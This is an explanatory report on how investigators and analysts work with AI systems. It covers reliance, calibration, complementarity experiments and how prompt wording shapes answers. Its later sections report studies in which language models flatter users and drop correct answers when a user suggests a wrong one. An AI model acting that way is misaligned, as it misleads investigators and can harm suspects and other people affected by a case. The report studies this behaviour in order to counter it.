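# How investigators and analysts work with AI: asking questions, judging confidence and combining machine outputs with their own reasoning

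## What do investigators use AI systems for, and which skills does that call for?

An investigator is anyone whose job is to establish what happened, or what is happening, from incomplete evidence. This includes detectives, fraud examiners, intelligence analysts, forensic examiners and people who trace computer intrusions. Many of them now work with AI systems that search records, transcribe and translate recordings, rank leads, summarise case files and propose explanations. The investigator has to decide what to do with the system's output, which can be anything from a single score to a finished report.

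Agencies turn to AI mainly because they hold more material than people can read. It would take millions of analysts to get through everything available, according to Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), guidance from the British defence ministry's science laboratory. Police forces have the same problem on a smaller scale. Axios' *AI is reshaping police detective work, starting with cold cases* (2026) reported that nearly 70% of investigators in a 2025 survey said they lacked the time to review all the digital data in their cases. The survey was conducted by Cellebrite, which sells software for extracting data from phones.

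### What AI does at each step

In a hypothetical case, an investigator suspects that an official secretly controls a supplier. The investigator has 4,000 invoices, a register of 1 million companies and an AI assistant.

Investigators start by framing the question. "Secretly controls" could mean that the official owns shares through a relative, can sign for the supplier's bank account, or tells its director what to do, and each reading leads to different records. An AI assistant can suggest readings, but people still choose among them, at least in official doctrine. CIA Director Ratcliffe (2026) said that "only people can decide which path to follow" in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*.

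The next stage is gathering, which intelligence agencies call collection. Some systems compare a name, a face or an address with a large file and return the most likely matches in ranked order, as when the assistant checks the names of the official's relatives against the directors of a million companies. Others translate and summarise. The NSA, the US agency that intercepts communications, has a program that identifies speakers and translates across more than 90 languages, so analysts only need to read the relevant fraction, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. In Oklahoma City, detectives use a commercial tool called Longeye on recorded jail calls. One detective's weekly listening fell from about 20 hours to under five, and a colleague who used the tool to translate ten calls found a confession in them, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Detectives test out a potential crime-fighting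 partner*.

Investigators also use AI to form hypotheses. Closure, a rival product, can suggest alternative theories and suspects after processing the evidence, and the police chief of Anchorage, Alaska, told Axios that this helps detectives "tighten up loose ends" before trial. In the supplier case, alternative theories would be that the official takes bribes from the supplier but doesn't control it, or that the supplier won its contracts on price.

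Testing a hypothesis means looking for evidence that would be different if the hypothesis were false. Bribery and secret ownership might both involve payments to the official's household, so payments alone would not show which had occurred. A document in which the official appoints the supplier's director would point to ownership. An assistant can search for such a document in minutes, once someone has worked out what to look for.

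Reporting is the last stage. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the finished document usually leaves out the alternatives an analyst considered and the source biases they weighed. It proposes that AI tools record each step, so that readers receive the analysis along with its summary.

An AI agent runs several of these steps in a row. Given a goal, it plans a search, carries it out, reads the results and revises the plan. If asked who controls the supplier, an agent might pick 30 companies to examine, open 200 of the invoices and return two pages, and the investigator would have seen none of the choices in between. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a commentary with no experiment of its own, distinguishes three things that the user of an agent cannot be sure of: what path it will take, how well the evidence supports its fluent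 output, and whether it still behaves as it did last week, since updates, new tools and stored memories can all change it.

### Present use in agencies

On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced "AI coworkers" for the agency's analysts. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), they would draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards (its rules for sound analysis) and flag trends for people to review. Ellis expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. He also said the agency had used AI for the first time to generate an intelligence report.

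It is unclear how much people contributed to that report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) took it to involve no humans, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, summarising Politico, called it fully autonomous. The host of the event where Ellis spoke called it only "AI-assisted" in SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*. Neither Defense One nor Semafor named the model or the report's subject, so outsiders cannot tell how good the report was.

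Britain's government launched a national centre called PoliceAI on 10 June 2026, with £75 million over three years. Pilots in up to ten forces will help officers triage, disclose and summarise digital evidence, and all forces will follow in 2027. The government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* cites a kidnapping case in which police used AI to review 800 hours of footage in three hours. The government promises independent tests of accuracy and bias but gives no error rate for the early trials. Independent evidence from the field is scarce everywhere. As of June 2026, the College of Policing, which sets standards for British policing, had not yet chosen the forces for its own study, *Review and process evaluation of AI digital investigation tools*. The Oklahoma City figures come from the tool's users, and most cases involving Longeye had not yet reached a verdict.

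*NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's cybersecurity chief expects tasks that now take days or weeks to go "much faster". But the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that model outputs will always require a human to "double-, triple-check", as ExecutiveGov reported. Kosiba was speaking mainly about compliance with the law, but checking takes time whatever its purpose. Analysts who reread everything save no time, so somebody has to choose which outputs to check.

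### Teammate or tool?

In human-AI teaming, people and AI systems work on a shared task and each affects what the other does. The idea grew out of research on automation, which a US National Academies committee reviewed in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military uses. Early work by Paul Fitts (1951) and by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank (1978) dealt with how to divide functions between person and machine. By the mid-1990s, some researchers were describing AI as a teammate to human operators.

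In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See reviewed research on how far people trust automation. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behavior, and Lee and See treated trust as only one of its causes. Self-confidence and workload also affect it. A detective with 800 hours of footage and a deadline may rely on software they do not much trust. Well-placed trust does not guarantee good results either. The National Academies committee cited conflicting experiments on this. One explanation it cited for the conflict is that if person and machine tend to fail on the same cases, it makes no difference which of the two the person follows.

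Researchers disagree about whether "team" is the right word. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2021 that it misleads users, who will expect a colleague and be disappointed. He preferred terms like "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the system serves human goals and that people stay in control. The committee granted that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of what a good teammate needs, but it kept the word. It pointed out that soldiers already work in teams with dogs without giving them equal authority or responsibility. A map or a helmet is not a teammate in this sense, because the soldier relies on it but its capabilities don't depend on the soldier's.

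That last test, interdependence, is hard to apply. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers on human-AI teams and found five kinds of team. In one paper they discuss, a person and a face recognition system decide whom to let into a building; in another, two people and an AI fly reconnaissance together. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings about one kind of team apply to another, and found no definition that reliably separates a teammate from a tool.

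The label matters little to an investigator. If the assistant only looks up a company number, the investigator needs to know how often the lookup fails. If its summary of the invoices determines which companies the investigator examines next, and the investigator's comments then guide its next search, an early mistake by either can affect all the work that follows. Shneiderman's worry about inflated expectations applies to both arrangements, and agencies are now buying the second.

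### Four outcomes of a decision

An assistant might report that a company on the register belongs to the official's brother-in-law. This match may be right or wrong, and the investigator may accept or reject it.

| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The investigator accepts it** | Appropriate reliance: a true link enters the case | Over-reliance: an innocent company becomes a lead |
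| **The investigator rejects it** | Under-reliance: the case loses a true link | Appropriate reliance: a false link goes no further |

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting correct ones. Checking an output before deciding whether to accept it takes time but usually leads to a better decision.

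How often investigators accept an assistant's outputs is a poor measure of their skill, which lies in telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. If the assistant classifies 95% of the 4,000 invoices correctly, an investigator who accepts everything takes in 200 errors, while one who rejects everything discards 3,800 correct results. Ranked lists can also lead investigators to accept results they haven't checked. An investigator who reads only the top 50 invoices is relying on the assistant's ranking to decide that the other 3,950 can wait.

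### How investigation differs from a laboratory task

A researcher running an experiment on reliance normally has an answer key and can tell which cell of the table each decision falls into, but investigators often cannot. Dstl distinguishes puzzles, which new information can solve and whose answers people can check, from mysteries, where the analyst may never know the answer. For example, who owns the supplier's shares is a puzzle, while whether its director takes orders from the official in unrecorded conversations may always remain a mystery.

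Feedback also comes late, if it comes at all. A fraud case can take years to reach a verdict, and even the verdict is only a judgment on the evidence. Analysts who recommend a course of action rarely learn what would have happened under another one. Dstl gives this as one reason its controlled experiments on AI and analysts were less helpful than it had hoped.

Unlike doctors reading a scan, investigators may also have evidence that was made to deceive them. People who set up a front company write its papers to look ordinary, so an accurate summary of those papers will repeat the deception.

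A volunteer who trusts a wrong answer in an experiment might lose a small bonus, but an investigator who does so may harm someone else, such as the supplier's blameless director or a suspect in custody. Aramis Ayala, a former Florida state's attorney, said in a story carried by The Indiana Lawyer that investigators who cannot independently verify what an AI system found risk perjuring themselves in court.

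All this limits what investigators can learn from experience. Those who seldom find out which outputs were wrong need other ways to judge how much to trust the system.

### The four skills

Investigators and analysts who work with AI need to know how to question the system, judge how much confidence an output deserves, decide whether to rely on it, and combine it with other evidence and their own judgment. The Cipher Brief reports that Ellis has said CIA analysts are experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite AI outputs.

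Questioning covers what the investigator asks for and in what form. Asking "Does the official control this supplier?" invites an opinion, whereas asking for every company that shares an address with one of the official's relatives, with the register entry for each, produces something a person can check. Wording also matters because language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe or want.

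Investigators often start judging confidence from the system's stated confidence, expressed as a probability or in words. Stated confidence is useful to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that it matches the system's accuracy. About 80% of the claims that a well-calibrated system makes with 80% confidence are true.

Discrimination is separate from calibration. It is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Suppose 40 of the 4,000 invoices were false. A system that gave every invoice a 1% chance of being false would be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination, so it wouldn't help an investigator choose which invoices to read.

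The base rate is the share of all the cases searched that are what the investigator is looking for. Suppose the official secretly controls ten of the million companies on the register, and a matching tool finds all ten but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest. It will return about 1,010 names, of which about 1,000 are wrong. Although the tool makes few mistakes per company, a name on its list is about 99% likely to be a false lead.

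Investigators decide how far to rely on an AI output, choosing to accept, check or reject it based on their confidence in it and how serious a mistake would be. The best-known hazard is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. Haste and inexperience also cause over-reliance.

Investigators seldom have an AI output as their only evidence, so they need to combine it with the rest. If a register match and an AI assistant's summary both rest on the same mistaken entry, they amount to one piece of evidence. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026) also warns that analysts may give too much weight to AI assessments that sound authoritative.

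Each of these skills draws on metacognition, which is monitoring and directing one's own thinking, including knowing how sure to be. An investigator who overrates their own ability to spot a false invoice will reject good outputs, and underrating it will lead them to accept bad ones. In *Cognitive Readiness for Human-AI Collaboration*, Tremblay, de Hemptinne and colleagues reviewed 192 articles published up to January 2026 on what people need to work with AI. They identify metacognitive awareness and matching trust to a system's real abilities as particularly critical, but add that researchers have not yet fully worked out how to measure either one.

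## Do experts do better with AI, and is working with it a skill of its own?

An investigator can do better work with an AI system than without it and still do worse than the system alone. A study that only compares people with AI to people without it can't show this, because it measures augmentation, the gain over the person alone. Complementarity is a harder standard, which requires person and system together to do better than whichever is better alone.

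Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, illustrate the difference with an experiment in which online workers judged hotel reviews and photographs of birds. The AI advising them was right 73% of the time on both tasks. People working alone spotted fake reviews with 55% accuracy. The AI's advice raised this to 69%, still below the AI's own accuracy. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with advice, which was better than either people or the AI did alone. Comparing only people's scores with and without advice would make the reviews look like the greater success, with a gain of 14 points against 9.

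Both comparisons matter to an investigative agency. If the law requires a person to decide whom to search or charge, the agency can't use the AI alone, and it mainly needs to know whether the AI improves on what its staff do now. The agency can use complementarity to judge whether the person's involvement makes the results more or less accurate, which can help it decide how to divide the work.

### Results across hundreds of experiments

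For their 2024 review, Vaccaro and her co-authors found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. These gave 370 comparisons, which they put on one scale using Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores (the standard deviation), with a correction for small samples.

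People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than roughly 74% of people working without it. But the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose among fixed options (-0.27). Tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, but this was based on only 34 comparisons and could have been chance.

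Whether the person or the AI was better at the task to begin with made a larger difference. The pair did better than either alone, by 0.46, when people were more accurate than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI was more accurate. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

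Most of the AI in those experiments predates today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, using studies that hardly overlap with the earlier set. AI agents built on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra screened the literature, read the papers and extracted the numbers. As of October 2026, the agents had found 420 papers with 1,955 comparisons. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI trailed the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35.

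The pattern held after the technology changed, but the size of the effects is uncertain. Removing eight outlying experiments reduces the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20. Gains over people alone were larger in small experiments than in large ones, so the 0.53 figure may be too high. The standard is also slightly too hard to beat, because it is the higher of two noisy scores. The review includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the models it covers are probably well behind those now in use.

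Few of these experiments involved anyone like a detective. The 2026 review finds that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, which is mildly encouraging for professionals. But "other participants" is a broad category, and the comparison can't separate the effect of expertise from other differences between the studies.

### Where experts lose the gain

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) worked out when a person and an AI system achieve complementarity, meaning that the pair does better than either would alone. They considered yes-or-no questions that the person and the AI both answer before the person makes the final decision. If the person always sticks with an answer they share with the AI, only disagreements affect whether the pair does better. When the two disagree and the person keeps their own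 answer, the pair gains a case over the AI if the person is right and loses one if the person is wrong. The pair therefore beats the AI only if right decisions to keep outnumber wrong ones. By the same reasoning, it beats the person only if right decisions to switch to the AI's answer outnumber wrong ones. Complementarity occurs only when both conditions hold, and together they are enough to produce it.

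They then looked at seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and made a final decision. The last two columns give counts of what the clinicians did when they and the AI disagreed.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Kept own answer (right / wrong) | Switched to AI's answer (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
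| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Small bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |

In all seven studies, the clinicians improved on their own first answers. Their final answers were more accurate than the AI's in only three, and in those three their first answers were already at least slightly more accurate than the AI's. This matches the 2024 meta-analysis.

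Campagner and colleagues call the other four cases a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. I don't think their counts fit that explanation well.

 

In the four failures, clinicians switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one 169 times, but 1,339 times they kept a wrong answer when the AI was right. They lost accuracy mainly by relying on the AI too little. The set-up may have encouraged this, since people who have just committed to a diagnosis tend to defend it. Five of the seven AI systems were simulated, and the X-ray study used only 12 images.

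Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to an investigator's job, checking other people's findings. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, teams assessed whether published results in quantitative social science could be reproduced. Teams assisted by AI did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams working without AI. AI assistance often improves people's work, but experts can't assume it will improve theirs.

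One remedy is to give the person and the machine different questions to answer. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 review gave them separate parts of the task in advance. In the 2026 review, experiments with some division of labour showed better results on both comparisons, though those experiments may also have differed in other ways. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for achieving complementarity. Its principles are to divide up roles, define goals and constraints, direct attention and questioning, build shared stores of knowledge, and keep training and evaluating the team. In the supplier case, the assistant might compare addresses across the million companies while the investigator reads the contracts of the few that match.

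Feedback may also help. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that when people and AI are good at different kinds of cases, people have to learn when to trust their own judgment and when to take the AI's advice. It lists feedback and practice trials among the things likely to help. Investigators rarely get such feedback from live cases, but an agency could have its staff and AI system work together on old cases with known outcomes. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) argues for treating this kind of track record as one sign among others that a team works reliably enough to justify believing its outputs.

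### An experiment with soldiers studying intelligence

In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) tested an AI tool on a task much like an analyst's ordinary work. The 29 participants were active-duty soldiers aged 20 to 33 on a German master's course in intelligence and security studies, so they were students rather than working analysts.

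The soldiers had to brief a commander on the sarin attack of April 2017 in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Western governments blamed the Syrian air force, while Syria, Russia and Iran said bombs had hit an insurgent gas store. The soldiers were given 50 news articles, some of them in Russian, Arabic or Persian. All 50 contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", but only about a third were directly useful.

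Fourteen soldiers used deepCOM, a tool built mainly on a language model. It answered questions in plain German with references to the articles, summarized each article to a third to a half of its length, and highlighted names, places and dates. The other 15 had the same interface with an ordinary keyword search and no summaries or highlighting. Everyone had 25 minutes to answer factual questions, citing a source for each answer, and then five minutes to rate how likely various propositions were on NATO's five-step scale. Seven experienced military analysts produced the answer key without the AI functions or a time limit, taking nearly four hours on average.

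Soldiers with the tool scored 18.2 on the factual questions, against 11.5 for those without it. The gains were clearest on questions that could be answered in a few words. Nitzl and colleagues found no reliable difference on questions that needed longer answers with more argument. Scores in both groups fell towards the end of the 25 minutes as time ran out, so part of the advantage may be that the tool let people get through more questions.

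The tool's users also gave probability ratings closer to the experts' (an average gap of 0.85, compared with 1.04 for the other group), but the difference was clear on only two of the six topics. Their confidence ratings were no closer to the experts' than the other group's. Agreement with experts is a weaker test than agreement with the facts, particularly for an event whose causes governments dispute.

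The AI search got two trick questions wrong because it always found some passage that looked like an answer. It was asked which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed the attack, and what signs there were of a conventional explosion without poison gas. The right answer to both was that there were none. This weakness matters a great deal in investigations, where someone who asks which of the official's relatives own shares in the supplier may need to hear that none of them do.

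The experiment did not test the AI alone, so it is evidence only of augmentation. The model dates from 2024 or earlier, and one of the four researchers works for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. Even so, the design reproduces the problem of having too much to read and too little time, which most laboratory tasks leave out.

### A separate ability

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) tested whether working with AI takes a skill beyond being good at the task, using data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without an AI system. If it doesn't, the best investigators should also be the best at using AI, and agencies would not need to select or train for it separately.

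Their method comes from item response theory, which test designers use to compare people who answered questions of different difficulty. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between a person's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%, and it rises to 73% when ability is one unit higher. Nobody can observe ability (θ) or difficulty (b) directly, so the model estimates them together from all the answers. It assigns high difficulty to questions that most people miss and high ability to people who solve hard questions.

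Riedl and Weidmann estimated each person's ability to solve problems with AI, κ, separately from their ability to solve them alone. If AI gave everyone the same boost, a single ability per person would predict both sets of answers equally well, but it predicts them less well than two. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which draws on their results, reports a difference of 50.9 (standard error 10.2) on a standard measure of how well a model predicts answers it has not seen, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The two abilities are still related. People who were strong alone did best overall with AI, although weaker people gained the most.

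GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, by 23. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but they are measured against people working alone, which makes them augmentation. To show complementarity, people with AI must also outperform the AI alone. A blog post about the research, *Your smartest employees might be your worst AI collaborators* (2025), puts GPT-4o alone at 71%, Llama alone at 39% and people with Llama at 78%. If those second-hand figures are right, people with Llama did better than either Llama or people alone, and the same was probably true of people with GPT-4o. That would go against the usual finding when the AI is the stronger partner. Perhaps people contribute more in a conversation than when they choose between two finished answers.

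Riedl and Weidmann link success with AI to perspective-taking, or theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what someone else knows and adapt to it. People who were better at it did better with AI but no better alone. The same person's perspective-taking also varied from moment to moment, and the quality of the AI's responses varied with it. In an investigation, this skill could help an analyst realise that they need to tell an assistant reading the supplier's emails that "the uncle" is the staff's nickname for the official.

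People who did well with AI on problems it can solve also tended to do well with it on problems it can't, with a correlation of 0.80. This counts against another possible explanation, that skilled users simply hand over the problems the AI can solve, because their advantage should then vanish on the rest.

The link with perspective-taking is a correlation, since nobody assigned people to be good or bad at it. General intelligence is unlikely to explain it, because it should have helped people working alone too, but writing skill or willingness to keep a conversation going might. *Claims of emergence* also reports that access to AI brought no benefit at zero theory of mind, but the estimate (-0.07) has an interval from -0.84 to 0.70, which is consistent with either real help or harm.

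The tasks were short problems with known answers, unlike a fraud inquiry that runs for months. Both models date from 2024. Newer ones may be better at interpreting vague requests, which would make perspective-taking matter less, or they may do so much unsupervised that an early misunderstanding does more harm. Lou and colleagues warn that it is often unclear which findings about earlier, more limited systems apply to AI agents.

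Some evidence suggests that success depends on the match between person and system as well as on the person. In *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) paired 1,258 people with AI agents to make advertisements and randomly varied each agent's "personality" through its instructions. Extraverted people produced worse advertisements with an agent instructed to be conscientious, by 0.39 standard deviations, and conscientious people did worse with an agreeable one, by 0.29. In the pairings with the largest losses, the agent pushed back slightly less and took direction slightly more. The experiment tested advertising rather than investigative work and took place in October 2024, but it suggests that a person's κ with one system may not carry over to another.

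Campagner and colleagues look for the skill in metacognition. An expert who can tell when their answer is likely to be wrong will keep the right answers and give up the wrong ones, which is what complementarity requires. Perspective-taking would help an investigator get better output from the AI, and metacognition would help them decide what to do with it, so the two accounts are compatible.

### When the machine matches the expert

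Forecasting resembles intelligence analysis more than bird identification does. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The questions have definite answers within months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which is effectively a tie. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

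Other contests have had similar results. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that AI models probably now match people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment, a company that sells such people's forecasts, disagrees. Its *Not So Fast* argued that language models had not matched its forecasters in work for clients, but acknowledged that the sample was small.

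Individual skill still makes some difference. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer contest. The tie also depended on choosing the right bots, since a team of all 274 scored 12.08 points below the professionals.

An analyst who is only as accurate as an AI system can still improve on its results. Suppose each gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. If they miss the same 20, combining their answers won't help. If they share only ten of their mistakes, they disagree on 20 questions, and an analyst who always knew which answer was right would get 90 right. Settling the disagreements by tossing a coin would leave the score at about 80. The analyst's value therefore depends on making different mistakes from the AI and recognising which of them is right when they disagree. The Metaculus scores don't show whether professionals and bots meet those conditions, because the two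 competed against each other instead of working together.

The professionals' scores may already reflect some help from AI. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who has worked with the AI forecasting firm Preseen, wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. He thinks a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, and that the open question is how much human supervision AI agents still need. In his view, the agents sometimes misapply probability, are too sure of their reasoning or miss connections that other forecasters would make. People have these flaws too, as he notes, so supervisors help only when they catch errors they wouldn't have made themselves.

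People may stay ahead of AI for longer on conditional questions, which ask what would follow if something else happened. Analysts often get these questions, such as whether a militia would split if its leader died. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported in November 2026 that AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions in a test about a year earlier. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute believed the systems still trailed the best human forecasters on these questions, but expected steady improvement.

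Investigators also differ from forecasters in what they know. Metaculus contestants work largely from public information, which a bot can read faster than any person. A detective who has interviewed the supplier's director, or an analyst who knows that an informant has lied before, has evidence that the system lacks until someone enters it. Campagner and colleagues count such differences in information among the main sources of complementarity, and these differences can persist even when the machine reasons better than the person.

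## How should an investigator put questions and tasks to an AI system?

Investigators often reveal what they suspect when they give an AI system the information it needs. "Check whether the brother-in-law is fronting for the official" tells the assistant whom to look up, but also which answer the investigator expects. Language models tend to favour the expected answer. Training is a likely cause of this sycophancy, because developers adjust models to produce more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

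### Asking and telling

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, measured the effect of changing a prompt's wording while keeping its subject the same. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They used 40 yes-or-no questions on which reasonable people could disagree, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. A language model then turned each question into ten statements, which varied in how certain the user sounded (a flat statement, a belief or a conviction), whose view it was ("I believe" or "the user believes"), and whether they affirmed or denied the claim. The questions and statements together made 440 prompts.

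GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every prompt ten times. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 also graded the answers, giving 0 to 3 points for each of five signs of sycophancy, including flattery and avoiding disagreement.

Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while answers to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the scale. According to the published coefficients, the largest increase came from replacing a question with a flat statement, which multiplied the odds of a more sycophantic answer by about 16. Changing the flat statement to a belief multiplied the odds by a further 2.4, but changing the belief to a conviction multiplied them by only 1.1. Putting the view in the first person instead of the third multiplied them by about 1.2.

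Some of the gap in sycophancy between questions and statements comes from how it was measured. A neutral question contains no opinion, so a grader has little to mark as excessive agreement. The tests of remedies are more informative because they start from prompts where the user takes a position. Telling the model to answer "without being sycophantic" cut the odds of a more sycophantic answer by about 46%. Telling it to restate the user's claim as a question and then answer it cut them by 62%. Having a separate model do the rewriting and pass on only the question cut them by 81%.

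A plain instruction leaves the user's opinion in the prompt and relies on the model to discount it. Rewriting keeps the opinion out of the question being answered, and in the version with two models, the one that answers never sees the opinion. The UK AI Security Institute's shorter article, also called *Ask Don't Tell*, suggests an explanation that fits this: models infer how committed users are to a position and agree more with those who seem more committed.

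The experiment shows that questions draw less agreement. It could not test whether they also draw more accurate answers, because the prompts were about hobbies, relationships and health and had no right answers.

### Opinions about facts

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put about 42,600 questions with right answers to 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered each question without a suggestion from the user, and again after the user had suggested a right or wrong answer in one of 21 phrasings.

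After a wrong suggestion, the models abandoned about 20% of the answers they had got right on their own, averaged across topics. The figure was 24% for questions about people and 13% for history. The models also accepted wrong suggestions more often on harder questions. This is a problem for investigators, who mostly ask about people, often people too obscure for a model to know much about.

Every prompt in this experiment contained a question, usually "What do you think the answer is?", but an opinion stated before the question still influenced the answer. An investigator who writes "I think the official owns this company. Does the official own it?" is still suggesting an answer to the system.

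Models given the right answer fixed 53% of their mistakes, so withholding a correct hunch can leave a mistake uncorrected. But if a model often agrees with both right and wrong suggestions, its agreement is little evidence that a suggestion is right. Investigators can avoid most of this problem by sharing facts and holding back conclusions. For example, they can tell the assistant that "the uncle" in the supplier's emails is the official without saying that they think he is running the company.

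The most influential features of the phrasing were how confident the user sounded, whom the user named as the source of the suggestion, and whether the user spoke as "we". Claims of expertise or authority made little difference, changing accuracy by at most two percentage points between phrasings. The stakes also made little difference (at most four points), so telling a model that its answer will be used in a murder trial probably won't make it more careful.

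The largest effect came from the phrasing "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, accuracy fell from 57% to 28%. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may change the task, and a model could reasonably interpret it as a request to repeat the group's view. Investigators may still phrase questions this way, because they work in teams and write "we" out of habit.

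### Why "right?" and "maybe?" work differently

People often phrase a hunch as a statement with a tag on the end, such as "The brother-in-law owns it, right?" In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models and found that for many of them, this phrasing draws less agreement than a plain question. The results of Dubois and colleagues suggest that it should draw more, because it is halfway between a question and a statement.

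The models had to answer yes or no to questions about 20 everyday choices, such as what to call a cat or which job to accept. Parikh asked about both options in each choice so that a model's own preference would cancel out. On average, models said yes to 48% of plain questions ("Is Luna the better choice?"), 41% of those ending in "right?" and 68% of those ending in "maybe?". Of the 106 models, 103 agreed more often with the tentative "maybe?" than with the confident "right?".

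Older models tended to agree more when the user wrote "right?", and newer ones tended to agree less. Compared with the plain question, agreement rose by 4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and fell by 28 for GPT-6.1 Sol. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Newer models seem to resist the wording "right?" but still follow the user's preference.

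Parikh's results and those of Seo's group appear to conflict on how a user's confidence affects a model's answers. In the factual experiment by Seo's group, models were swayed least by users who said they were unsure, whereas Parikh's models agreed most with statements that ended in a tentative tag. Part of the difference may come from the wording. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can mean "Might Luna be better?", and a model can say yes to that for both names. The two experiments also used different models and different kinds of question, and Parikh could not distinguish a "no" from a refusal to choose.

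In both experiments, however, stating a view before asking about it shifted the answer towards that view. It is therefore safer to leave the view out than to look for a harmless way to phrase it, especially because the effect of a phrase like "right?" can reverse from one generation of models to the next.

### Witnesses, informants and models

Detectives already follow rules about wording when they interview people. An open question ("What happened next?") leaves the witness to supply the details. A closed question ("Was the car blue or green?") limits the witness to options the interviewer has thought of, and a leading question ("The car was blue, wasn't it?") supplies the answer. Interviewers learn to start with open questions, move to narrower ones and avoid leading ones.

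One reason is that a leading question can change what a witness remembers. In 1974 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car crash, then asked some how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other and others how fast they were going when they "hit" each other. The film showed no broken glass, but a week later 16 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group said they had seen some, compared with 7 of the 50 in the "hit" group.

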